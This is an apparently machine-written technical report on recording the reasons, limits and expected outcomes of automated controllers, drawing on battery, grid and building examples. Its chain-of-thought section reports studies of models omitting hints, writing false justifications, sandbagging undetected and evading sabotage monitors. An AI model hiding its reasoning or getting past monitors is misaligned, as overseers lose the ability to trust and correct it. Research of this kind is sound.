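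When the controller chooses by adding up the components, the explanation gives the exact reason for the choice, but the components are predictions and can be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents in a small grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. One was trained with HRA, an existing method that learns each component as if that reward type alone would decide every later action. This agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its gold component predicted gold after any move that kept the episode going, while its treasure component still predicted the treasure, so hitting the wall scored higher than finishing the episode. An explanation citing the expected gold would correctly report why the agent chose the move, even though the prediction was false.

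Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend updating every component on the assumption that the next action will be the one with the best total. They prove that the components converge to the correct values when the software stores them in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in their grid experiment the learned values came very close to the true ones.

In their other test, a simulated moon lander, the components showed that the crash penalty hardly influenced the decisions of the successful policies, which landed safely. Shaping rewards, the extra points that designers add to guide training, had the most influence, particularly those for speed and for distance from the landing pad. The components also revealed a training fault, because some reward types that could only be penalties had large positive values. A battery's software could check for this fault automatically by flagging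 any record in which the line term is above zero.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes reward decomposition among explanations by expected outcome, which fits because each component forecasts reward. The decomposition does not identify the measurements the forecast is based on. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, studied how saliency maps and reward bars affect non-experts' understanding of a learned agent. The accuracy of the bars must be checked separately against the reward the policy earns.

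### Policies that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should use readable models instead of explaining black-box ones. She reasoned that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. The user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputed that readable models are generally less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities.

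The usual example is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs and ends at an action. A tree for the battery could test how far the load exceeds the line limit and set an output between 2 and 8 MW in steps of 0.1 MW. Six tests are enough to distinguish the 61 possible outputs. The record can store the path through the tree, which takes almost no space.

One reply to Rudin is that this tree is small only because an engineer gave it the difference between load and limit as an input. A tree that receives load and limit separately and tests one at a time must approximate a sloping boundary with many small steps, and soon becomes too large to read. A robot that steers by camera has no short list of meaningful inputs.

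Another reply is that people can read a system's rules and still not understand its decisions. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that being built from symbols and rules does not by itself make a modern system explainable. Early expert systems could display the rules that led to a decision, but not the system's goals or strategy. The battery's path, "load exceeds limit by 6 MW, therefore deliver 6 MW", likewise omits the purpose, which is to keep the line from overloading.

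The path can also contain irrelevant conditions. Suppose the tree first tests whether the price is above average, and both branches lead to 6 MW when the line would otherwise be overloaded. The stored path begins with "price above average", although the price made no difference. Running the tree again with a below-average price would reveal this. The error is worse when engineers train a tree to imitate a neural network but still use the network to issue commands, because the record then contains the reasons for the tree's output instead of the network's.

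For the battery, Rudin's argument is the stronger one, because the inputs are few and meaningful and an engineer can check the whole rule before installing it. Her argument gets weaker as the inputs get closer to raw images or sound, because someone first has to build a component that turns pixels into "obstacle ahead", and that component is usually a neural network.

### Agents with goals and plans

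Some agents work from explicit goals and plans that a programmer wrote. Each plan has a triggering goal, a condition that must hold before the agent may choose it, and a list of steps. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) derives explanations for such agents from a time-stamped trace of their actions, beliefs and chosen plans. Its rules produce three kinds of reason: a goal the agent was pursuing, a condition it believed to be true, and a preference for one available plan over another.

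One example is a cleaning robot that checks one location after another. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer returns the goals in force, such as taking the garbage to the bin, and the belief that garbage was present at time 2. It also returns the reason the robot did not choose the plan for clean locations, which is that the plan's condition was not met. The time stamps matter because the robot repeats its actions. At time 1 it believed that there was no garbage, and an explainer that ignored time could attach that belief to the wrong action. If the trace doesn't contain the action at the time in question, the explainer returns no reasons.

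The agent must continually report its beliefs, goals and actions, and a separate program computes an explanation on request. Winikoff and colleagues give no timing figures. They translated the robot's trace into the explainer's format by hand, so the example demonstrates the rules but not a working recorder.

They say their assumptions may add extra factors to an explanation but never incorrect ones. That is a lenient standard for an action record, because an irrelevant factor in the reason field misleads the reader, just as the price test in the decision tree does. The method also assumes that each action appears in only one plan. A battery controller might end both its line-relief plan and its trading plan with "set output", so the programmer would have to give the two steps different names. Jason, the programming language they use, picks the first plan in the list whose condition holds.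 The explainer reports a preference only if someone has supplied one, so when asked why line relief ranks above trading, it may give no reason beyond the order of the list.

Such an agent can include a learned component. If a neural network uses the camera image to produce the belief that garbage is present, the explanation correctly gives that belief as the reason for picking up the garbage, but it does not cover why the network produced the belief.

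### Reasons that language models write

A language-model agent can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring this. Before every consequential action, the agent consults four layers of rules, from global ones down to those for the particular situation, then proceeds, corrects itself or refers the matter to a person, and the software logs the reasoning. Bandara and colleagues consider the ability to write down which rules applied, and why, essential for auditing, but they acknowledge that the same question can produce different rulings on different runs.

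An agent of this kind takes seconds to write its text, so it could set the battery's targets every few minutes but would need a faster controller to carry them out. The larger problem is that the text may not describe what produced the action.

Researchers test this mainly by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint pointing to one of the answers, and look at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. If the written reasoning in those cases never mentions the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer. Anthropic's researchers ran this test in April 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing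 wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The 41,832 runs come to seven per question per model, which matches one run without a hint and one with each kind. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

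| Measure | Share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring model, Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| Consistency hints, all models | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy hints, all models | 53.9% |
| Keyword search of the reasoning text | about 87.5% |
| Keyword search of the final answer text | about 28.6% |

The range shows that the low figures from 2025 do not hold for every model. Young found that training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The last two rows matter most for record-keeping, because an operator who stores only the agent's final message would lose most of the admissions. Young takes the gap to mean that models systematically suppress what they recognise. The keyword counts do not establish this, because a final answer is usually short and leaves out a great deal for ordinary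 reasons.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance on sycophancy hints. A more serious problem, which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026, is that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. A low score therefore proves that explanations left out the hint, but not that the rest of the reasoning was invented.

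Other tests remove or change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several: asking for the answer without any reasoning, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, and rewording it. If the answer stays the same with the filler, the model did not need the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether the continuation follows them. This tests something different, since a model might not need its reasoning and still be misled by an error in it.

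The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning seems to depend heavily on whether the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. This is a problem for routine control because a language model can subtract 40 from 46 without writing anything down, so a paragraph about the battery's 6 MW may have no effect on the command.

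The counterfactual test used earlier works here too, and is the most useful one for a controller. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the agent wrote that it chose 6 MW to relieve the line, an engineer can raise the stated limit to 44 MW and run the agent again. If the reason was faithful, the agent should now choose 2 MW. Because the agent's output varies between runs, the engineer has to run both versions several times and compare how often each output occurs.

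### How far developers rely on written reasoning

Developers and safety researchers value chains of thought mainly for monitoring. A chain of thought doesn't have to fully explain an action to be useful for this, as long as it reveals enough for a monitor to detect misconduct. Even for this purpose, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile.

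Their caution about fragility now looks justified. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reported that models could do little to shape their written reasoning, and treated this as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, but concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

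These results come largely from tests in which someone told the model to hide, which a plant operator wouldn't do. But the company expects the general trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written text, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes. It calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's architecture, which uses looped Transformers, could set a precedent that leads to models whose reasoning people can't read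 at all.

A written reason can make a reviewer miss more violations. In a simulated security exercise by the Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the reviewer missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, and in other published tests the reasoning helped reviewers catch problems in some cases. An auditor could guard against the effect with little effort by judging the action and its measurements before opening the reason field.

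### Before the action, after it, or from the computation

The result of an action can't influence a reason written beforehand, and the model takes that reason as input when it chooses the command, so the text may affect the choice. Software can also hold the action back until the reason exists. But the filler and hint tests show that none of this guarantees the text did affect the command.

A reason written after an action can't have influenced it. Asking the same model for the reason doesn't help much, because the model works from the conversation and the log, much as an outsider would, and may have no access to the calculation that produced the command.

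Multipliers, reward components, tree paths and execution traces come from quantities the controller used to choose its action, so anyone with the stored data can recompute them. But they explain only the explicit part of the controller, not the network that forecasts a reward component or the camera model that may inform the cleaning robot's belief.

Language models can move some of their work into the explicit part. Young describes Faithful CoT, in which the model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs it to get the answer. A battery agent could write out the optimisation problem and pass it to a solver. The record would then contain an exact reason for choosing 6 MW, given that problem, but would still rely on the model's own explanation of why it wrote that problem and not another. Young notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody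 can translate into symbols.

### When no faithful reason is available

The record can still contain true statements about the action, provided each one is recorded with its basis. For a battery controlled by a learned policy, the reason field might look like this.

| Entry | Basis |
|---|---|
| Policy version 12 returned 6 MW from the stored inputs | Log of the run |
| With the line limit at 41 MW, the policy returns 5 MW; with the price 10% higher, 6 MW | Policy run again with one input changed |
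| Largest attribution: load, +4 MW, against a reference load of 38 MW | SHAP, with its reference case |
| Text written before the action: "relieve the line" | Agent's own statement, unverified |
| Purpose of the action | Not available |

The second entry is the most informative for the computation it takes, because each altered input requires only one more run of the policy. It shows that the output depended on the limit in this situation, but not that the policy was protecting the line, since a network might have learned the same dependence for another reason, such as a price pattern in its training data. If the limit isn't among the inputs, nobody can run this test, and the entry should state that the policy was trained for a fixed limit of 40 MW.

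When a separate safety check changes the policy's proposal, the record can include an exact reason for the change even if it has none for the proposal itself. For example, if a written rule raises the proposal from 2 MW to 6 MW to respect a line limit, that limit explains the extra 4 MW but not the original 2 MW.

Software designers should allow "not available" as an entry in the reason field. If the field requires a sentence, a language model will supply one for every action, and an auditor won't be able to identify the actions that nobody can explain.

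## The limit that permitted the action

The line limit forced the battery to raise its output to 6 MW, which was permitted because the stored energy allowed up to 8 MW. An inspector needs the 8 MW limit and its origin to judge how close the controller came to exceeding it.

### Four kinds of limit

An equipment rating is the most a machine can safely take or deliver, such as the inverter's 10 MW. The rating usually applies to the command itself, so software only has to compare the two numbers.

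A safety condition applies to the state of the system, such as the flow on a line, the charge in a battery or the temperature of a room. The controller influences that state but does not set it directly, so checking the condition requires measuring the state and often predicting it. Luo and colleagues write that their chiller controller could guarantee limits on its own settings, but that no controller could guarantee hard limits on future sensor readings.

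People choose operating rules and could have chosen different ones. DeepMind, for example, kept its cooling system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings in exchange for safety.

Authority determines whether the controller may act. It can depend on the place, the time or an operator's consent. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* points out that an action allowed in simulation may need a person's approval when a robot works among people. An action can satisfy every physical limit and still be unauthorised, for example if an operator has switched the battery to manual control.

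Suppose the battery's owner also caps its daily discharge, and the shift operator has enabled automatic control until 18:00. At 17:20 the decision component proposes 2 MW and a later stage applies the limits. The record could then contain these entries.

| Limit and version | Kind | Value at that moment | Set by | Margin at 6 MW | Effect on the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter output, v1 | Equipment rating | 10 MW | Manufacturer | 4 MW | None |
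| Stored energy, v4 | Safety condition | 8 MW | Owner's engineers | 2 MW | None |
| Line flow, v7 | Safety condition | 40 MW | Grid company | 0 MW | Raised it from 2 to 6 MW |
| Daily discharge, v12 | Operating rule | 30 MWh | Owner | 12 MWh | None |
| Automatic control, grant 318 | Authority | Enabled until 18:00 | Shift operator | 40 minutes | None |

The version matters because limits change. If the grid company lowers the line limit next month, an auditor who checks today's action against the new figure will wrongly find a breach. The value at that moment matters because some limits change continuously without being edited, such as the stored-energy limit, which falls as the battery discharges. With the name of whoever set the limit, an investigator knows whom to ask and can also see if an operator loosened a limit just before relying on it.

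Margins should stay in their own units, because a single "percentage of safety remaining" would hide the difference between 2 MW of spare output and 40 minutes of remaining authority. A yes or no is too coarse for the last column; Or lists five possible decisions about a proposal: authorise it, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or refer it to a person.

### Safety filters

A safety filter passes, alters or blocks each proposal before it reaches the equipment. In an approach called shielding, engineers work out which actions keep the system safe in each state, and the filter blocks or replaces any other action. A common replacement is the permitted action closest to the proposal, called a projection. The battery's permitted range is 6 to 8 MW, so the filter raises a proposal of 2 MW to 6 MW, passes 7 MW unchanged, and lowers 9 MW to 8 MW.

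With more than one machine, "closest" needs a definition. Suppose two batteries each propose 1 MW and the line needs 6 MW from them together. A filter that minimises the sum of the squared changes adds 2 MW to each. For a filter that minimises the sum of the absolute changes, that split and adding all 4 MW to one battery are equally close. The record should name the measure of distance, because otherwise nobody can explain why one battery supplied more power than the other.

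Another approach hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified thoroughly. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which the simpler controller can override one that performs better but is less thoroughly verified. The fallback replaces the whole command, so the record has to name which controller issued the command. The fallback must also take over early enough to keep the system safe. If a warehouse robot needs 0.95 m to stop, a fallback that takes over 0.8 m from an obstacle cannot stop it in time.

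### A control barrier function for the battery

A control barrier function turns a condition on the system's state into a limit on the present command. Let h be the battery's energy above its minimum charge, in MWh. The battery is safe while h is at least zero. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a rate constant that an engineer chooses. Ignoring losses, an output of u megawatts lowers h by u megawatt-hours per hour, so dh/dt = −u and the condition becomes

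u ≤ γh

With 4 MWh above the minimum and γ = 2 per hour, the battery may deliver at most 8 MW. The 6 MW command is allowed because it is 2 MW below that limit.

The discharge limit tightens as the battery empties. Even if the battery always discharged at its limit, its energy above the minimum would follow h = 4e^(−2t), with t in hours. It would halve about every 21 minutes and never reach zero. The method therefore guarantees that the battery stays above its minimum, without predicting the load or the price.

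The 8 MW figure depends on a measurement, the 4 MWh, and a design choice, the value of γ. At γ = 1 the same battery could deliver only 4 MW, and the line would carry 42 MW. The record must therefore include both values.

Most systems need a more complicated barrier function, which is hard to find. In *Advanced Safety Filter for Smooth Transient Operation of a Battery Energy Storage System*, Schneeberger, Dörfler and Mastellone (2024) found one for the current of a battery's inverter using sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. In their simulations, the filter does not change the ordinary controller's commands within a region of normal operation, and it returns the system to that region in a finite time after a disturbance. *Transient Safety Filter Design for Grid-Forming Inverters* (2020) uses the same mathematics to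 compute bounds on inverter commands that vary with the system's state and are quick to evaluate.

The guarantee is only as good as the measurement of h. If the meter reads 1 MWh too high, the filter keeps the measured energy above the minimum, but the real energy can fall up to 1 MWh below it. The more conservative check in Or authorises an action only if it is safe in every state the evidence leaves open. If the true figure could be 0.5 MWh below the 4 MWh reading, the limit is 7 MW and the margin shrinks to 1 MW. If it could be 1.25 MWh below, the limit is 5.5 MW and the 6 MW command fails, although nothing about the battery has changed. The record should include the uncertainty the filter assumed. It should also include the age of the reading because, as Or warns, a low-level controller will accept a command based on an out-of-date map if it treats the map as valid.

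### When two limits conflict

At a steady 6 MW, the battery's energy above the minimum falls from 4 to 3 MWh in ten minutes. The stored-energy limit is then 6 MW and still falling. If the load stays at 46 MW, no command can satisfy both limits after that. About five and a half minutes later, the battery has 2.5 MWh left above the minimum and may deliver only 5 MW, so the line carries 41 MW.

A record with the entry "permitted by stored energy, limit 5 MW" would be accurate but badly misleading, because it omits the overload. The record has to show which limit the controller exceeded, by how much, and under what rule.

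| Item | Requirement | Actual | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored energy, v4 | Battery at most 5 MW | 5 MW | Held, no margin |
| Line flow, v7 | Line at most 40 MW | 41 MW | Gave way by 1 MW |
| Priority rule, v2 | Stored energy before line | Applied | Approved by the owner and the grid company |

The priority is debatable. The line is overloaded now, and the remaining 2.5 MWh could supply 6 MW for 25 minutes before the battery reached its minimum charge. But after that, the line would carry the full 46 MW, and the overload would grow from 1 MW to 6 MW. The better choice depends on how long the load will stay high and how much heat the line can take. The battery's owner and the grid company have to settle this beforehand, since the controller has only a tenth of a second to choose. Without the priority rule in the record, an investigator can't tell whether the controller followed their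 decision or made an error.

### Google's two-layer check

Google's data centres have used an arrangement of this kind for years. In 2018, DeepMind listed eight safety mechanisms around the cooling system, including checks of each command in the cloud and then on site. Before these checks, the software estimated its confidence in each possible action and eliminated low-confidence ones. Monitoring continued afterwards, and the system would automatically move to a neutral state if a safety constraint was breached. If operators left AI control, the system switched smoothly to the site's existing rules to avoid sudden changes.

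The two checks use separate lists of constraints, so the local list may catch a mistake in the cloud list. Separate lists don't help if both checks rely on the same faulty thermometer, so the record should contain the result of each check and the readings it used. DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, but did not report how often either check rejected an action, which would have been better evidence about the checks.

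The 2022 system for two commercial buildings saved 9% and 13%. To test a proposed action, Luo and colleagues had a group of neural networks predict each of 24 constrained quantities, and kept the action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. Suppose chilled water must stay at or below 8 °C, the average prediction is 7.4 °C and α is 2. With a disagreement of 0.2 °C, the test figure is 7.8 °C and the action passes. With 0.4 °C it is 8.2 °C, and the software discards the action although the prediction itself is within the limit. A record with only the prediction and the limit would make that rejection look like a fault.

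*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the system returned control to the building's existing rules when no action passed, and that it met the comfort constraints about as often as the old controller. Luo and colleagues say the system satisfies its constraints, but their test keeps the plant within its limits only if the networks predict correctly, and they made manual adjustments when necessary.

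### The Decision Transformer grid controller

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a much faster check. The controller adjusts 48 generators in a simulation of the grid in north-eastern North America. Every 100 milliseconds, a Decision Transformer proposes new power levels. This neural network predicts the next action from recent states and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word.

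Each proposal then goes through two checks. The first takes about 2 milliseconds. It limits how fast generators may change output, estimates the resulting flow on all 233 lines with a linear approximation, and compares the flows with the lines' emergency ratings. The second treats the whole grid as a single spinning machine and simulates the next second in under a millisecond. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would change too quickly or fall below 59.4 Hz, where the grid would start disconnecting customers. If either check fails, a conventional controller supplies the command. The whole cycle averages about 10 milliseconds, which would fit easily within the invented battery's interval.

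An early version of the network proposed absolute power levels that jumped by gigawatts, and the line check rejected every proposal. After Shamseldein changed it to propose small adjustments instead, the checks rejected 0.78% of proposals in the main test. That rate depended heavily on the grid's inertia, the resistance of its spinning machines to changes in frequency.

| Simulated grid | Inertia | Proposals rejected |
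|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 s | 99.9% |
| Inertia reduction level 15% | 4.1 s | 99.9% |
| Inertia reduction level 30%, used for training | 3.1 s | 1.6% |
| Inertia reduction level 50% | 2.1 s | 11.5% |

On the original grid, the conventional controller therefore issued 999 of every 1,000 commands. A log that credited them to the neural network would be almost entirely wrong. Shamseldein attributes the rejections to the network having been trained on a different grid. This is only partly convincing, because the training data covered inertia values from 3 to 8 seconds. Both grids with 99.9% rejections fall within that range, while the grid with 11.5% falls outside it.

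The paper's safety claims need similar care. The simulator rebalanced supply and demand at every step, which held the frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller was running, so the absence of frequency violations is weak evidence that the checks work. The main result, a reduction of more than 99% in accumulated control error, is measured against a conventional controller whose error was already close to zero, as Shamseldein acknowledges. The training data are entirely synthetic.

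The published algorithm also shows why a record should identify the exact version of a check. Shamseldein attributes the rejected 1% to frequency changing too fast, but the printed algorithm tests only how low the frequency falls. It also compares estimated line flows with the ratings without the safety margin of about 10 MW that the error analysis recommends. When it rejects a proposal, it sends the conventional controller's command without applying either check to it, so a record saying that a fallback command "passed the safety stack" would be false.

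### A prediction is not a permission

High confidence in an action can be mistaken for permission to take it. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record format for AI agents that separates the two. An agent must write a record before making any lasting change. The record ends in a verdict on how well the evidence supports a claim, but the verdict doesn't authorise any action. The component that acts on the verdict applies its own policy and writes its decision back into the record. A missing or unreadable record never counts as approval.

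Chang and Chang give the example of a flood rescue. A model predicts that a boat will reach four stranded residents through the North Channel, with a success value of 0.92. The same record rates the model's support for that forecast at only 0.28 and marks the situation as very unfamiliar to the model, at 0.82. The gate holds the boat and allows only a drone inspection, which has its own record. The drone finds debris in the channel. The system keeps the original forecast, adds a revision that rejects it, and sends the boat by a longer route, with the human commander's approval where the policy requires it. Chang and Chang chose the numbers to illustrate the record format, so the example isn't evidence that the format improves rescues.

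The same reasoning applies to the battery. A forecast that the load will probably drop to 42 MW within a minute doesn't permit the line to carry 44 MW now. The grid company could write a rule that allows a one-minute overload based on such a forecast. That rule would then be the limit that permitted the action, and the forecast would be evidence that the rule's condition was met.

A format like this can't detect false entries. Chang and Chang say that their gates check whether the fields are consistent, not whether they are true, so an agent that invented a high support score would pass. *TRW* (2026), which applies the format in a rescue simulator with real geography, claims only that the record preserves the system's picture of the world, which may be wrong, and the reason the gate accepted it.

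Permission can also lapse during an action. In 1,000 simulated trials, the control layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, and rival filters that checked policies did equally well. When conditions changed during an action, the rivals, which checked only beforehand, detected none of the resulting violations, while continuous monitoring detected 61.3% and reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2% of cases. The battery gets a fresh check every 100 milliseconds. A robot arm making a ten-second movement needs repeated checks along the way, and its record needs to include the time of the last check.

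### Declared limits that did not hold

Engineers often call a constraint "hard" when the controller must never break it. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* tested how reliably such a constraint is kept, using a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels with a heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. Every 15 minutes, a controller set the heat pump to use as little energy as possible while keeping the temperature within a band around 22.5 °C. The band was narrower when the family was at home.

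Three controllers treated the band as a hard constraint. One used MPC, and the other two, SAC-Lagrangian and primal-dual DDPG, used reinforcement learning. Others treated the band as a soft constraint, with a penalty for each breach. The figures are averages over three 14-day test periods. One kelvin-hour (K h) is one degree outside the band for one hour.

| Controller | Comfort band | Energy, kWh/m² | Time outside the band, K h |
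|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | Follows a set temperature | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| MPC | Hard | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Hard | 2.81 | 7.49 |
| Primal-dual DDPG | Hard | 2.76 | 12.65 |
| MPC, penalty weight 2 | Soft | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| SAC, penalty weight 100 | Soft | 3.10 | 3.80 |

Every controller with a hard constraint broke it. As in training, some breaches were unavoidable, because a test could begin with the house outside the band and the heat pump couldn't cool it. The software therefore had to implement the hard constraint as a very large penalty. The SAC controller with a soft constraint and a weight of 100 used the most energy, but it spent less time outside the band than any controller with a hard constraint, so at least some of the hard-constrained controllers' breaches were avoidable.

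The breaches were small. The MPC's 4.34 K h is equivalent to one degree outside the band for a little over four hours in two weeks. Conditions were favourable, with perfect forecasts and a model that came from the simulation the MPC controlled. Even so, the model's predicted temperatures had a typical error of 0.25 °C in validation, so a plan that left a margin of 0.1 °C could easily end outside the band.

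"Comfort band: hard" therefore describes the software's design, not what happened. For an MPC, the record should again include the predicted excess. If the excess is positive, the controller planned the breach. If it is zero and the house still left the band, the model or a measurement was wrong, and an engineer has to look for a different fault.

### Limits that never reached the orders

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, although it had limits that might have prevented most of the loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

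Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the markets. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. A setting that activated a new function on those seven activated an old, disused one on the eighth. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signaled to the old function when a parent order was complete, and hadn't retested the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parents that were already filled. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

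Knight placed its checks against erroneous orders in the systems that handled orders before they reached the router. The 212 parent orders were legitimate and passed these checks. Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router, such as the SEC's example of a control that compares them with the orders entering it. The router had a limit on prices, but it did not cover orders that, like the 212, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

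The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. The limit had no effect because Knight hadn't linked the account to any automated control that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen didn't display the limits, so they had to remember them. The screen produced no automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disused function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

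Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013). For an action record, the important detail is that the limits were checked on parent orders, before the router split them into child orders. An entry saying that an order passed its limits would have been true of all 212 parent orders but would not have helped with the millions of child orders. If each child order had needed its own entry showing the account's $2 million limit, current position and remaining margin, the router would have had to look up those figures before sending the order. A missing or negative margin could then have stopped it automatically.

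## The outcome the controller expected

If the entry for the 6 MW command states the expected outcome precisely enough, the next meter reading can show that it was wrong, whereas no later event can contradict the command's reason or the limit that permitted it.

### What makes an expectation checkable

| Part | Battery's entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Flow on the line |
| Time | Next meter reading |
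| Value | 40.0 MW |
| Interval | 39.5 to 40.5 MW, with 95% probability |
| Forecast without action | 46.0 MW, with the battery at zero |
| Timestamp | Three milliseconds before the command |

An entry such as "the line will be relieved" is compatible with almost any reading. It gives no time, so the owner could claim success whenever the load happened to fall. It also gives no interval for the expected load, so nobody could tell whether a reading of 40.3 MW was an ordinary error or a sign of a fault.

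The entry includes a forecast without action because a reading of 40 MW doesn't show that the battery did anything. The load might have dropped by 6 MW on its own. The entry also has to define "without action". If it means that the battery delivers nothing, the forecast is 46.0 MW, the figure an owner who wants the battery to look useful will prefer. If it means that the battery keeps delivering the 5.9 MW it was delivering a tenth of a second earlier, the forecast is 40.1 MW.

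The command leaves no margin for error because the forecast is exactly at the line's limit. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the line will be slightly overloaded about half the time. To keep the whole interval within the limit, the battery would have to deliver 6.5 MW. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes software that applies this kind of check to a learned controller. The software puts an interval around the predicted trajectory and overrides the controller if the worst case in that interval would break a rule.

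The forecast also covers only the next reading, which is too soon to show a conflict that is ten minutes away. After ten minutes at a steady 6 MW, the battery's falling stored-energy limit will reach 6 MW and start to conflict with the line limit. A second entry, such as "stored-energy limit down to 6.0 MW in ten minutes", would give warning of this.

### Where expectations come from

Model predictive control already computes a predicted trajectory to choose its action, so the software only has to copy that trajectory into the record. The later part of the trajectory depends on the controller keeping to its current plan, but the controller replaces that plan at every step. If the greenhouse controller predicts 25 °C three steps from now and then cuts the cooling because clouds arrive, a different temperature doesn't prove the model wrong. The stored plan lets an engineer tell whether the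 difference came from an error in the model or a change of plan.

Some learned controllers have a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. To look further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that small errors accumulate. If the battery's model were wrong by 0.05 MW in the same direction at every step, a forecast ten seconds ahead would be wrong by 5 MW. They also point out that a few sampled futures cover only a fraction of what could happen.

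*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) trains a policy to output its current action and the actions it will probably take next. This gives a reader a short-term plan, but not the plan's expected effect on the line.

Many learned controllers have neither a model nor a plan. They have only a value function, which estimates long-run reward.

### Why a value doesn't say what will happen

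Under the reward function described earlier, an immediate value of −16 could mean that the battery delivers 6 MW and keeps the line at its limit, or that it delivers 2 MW and leaves the line 1.6 MW over the limit. Meters measure megawatts, so no meter reading can confirm or contradict the −16.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone with two routes. One ends at a treasure worth 4 points, and the other passes four coins worth 1 point each. Because later rewards count for slightly less, the routes' values are 3.26 and 3.52. These two numbers don't show how different the routes are.

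Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved this observation in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with an example in which the starting state has two actions, each leading to a different second state. In both second states, the better action earns 2 points and the worse one earns 1. The starting state is therefore worth 2 whichever action the agent intends to take, so no method can recover the intended route from that value.

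Yau and colleagues conclude that general methods of explaining intended outcomes after training are impossible, but their proof covers only what someone can infer from the values. Someone who also has the trained agent and a simulator can run the agent and watch what it does. However, the simulation shows what the agent would do under the simulator's conditions, which can differ from what it learned to expect in training.

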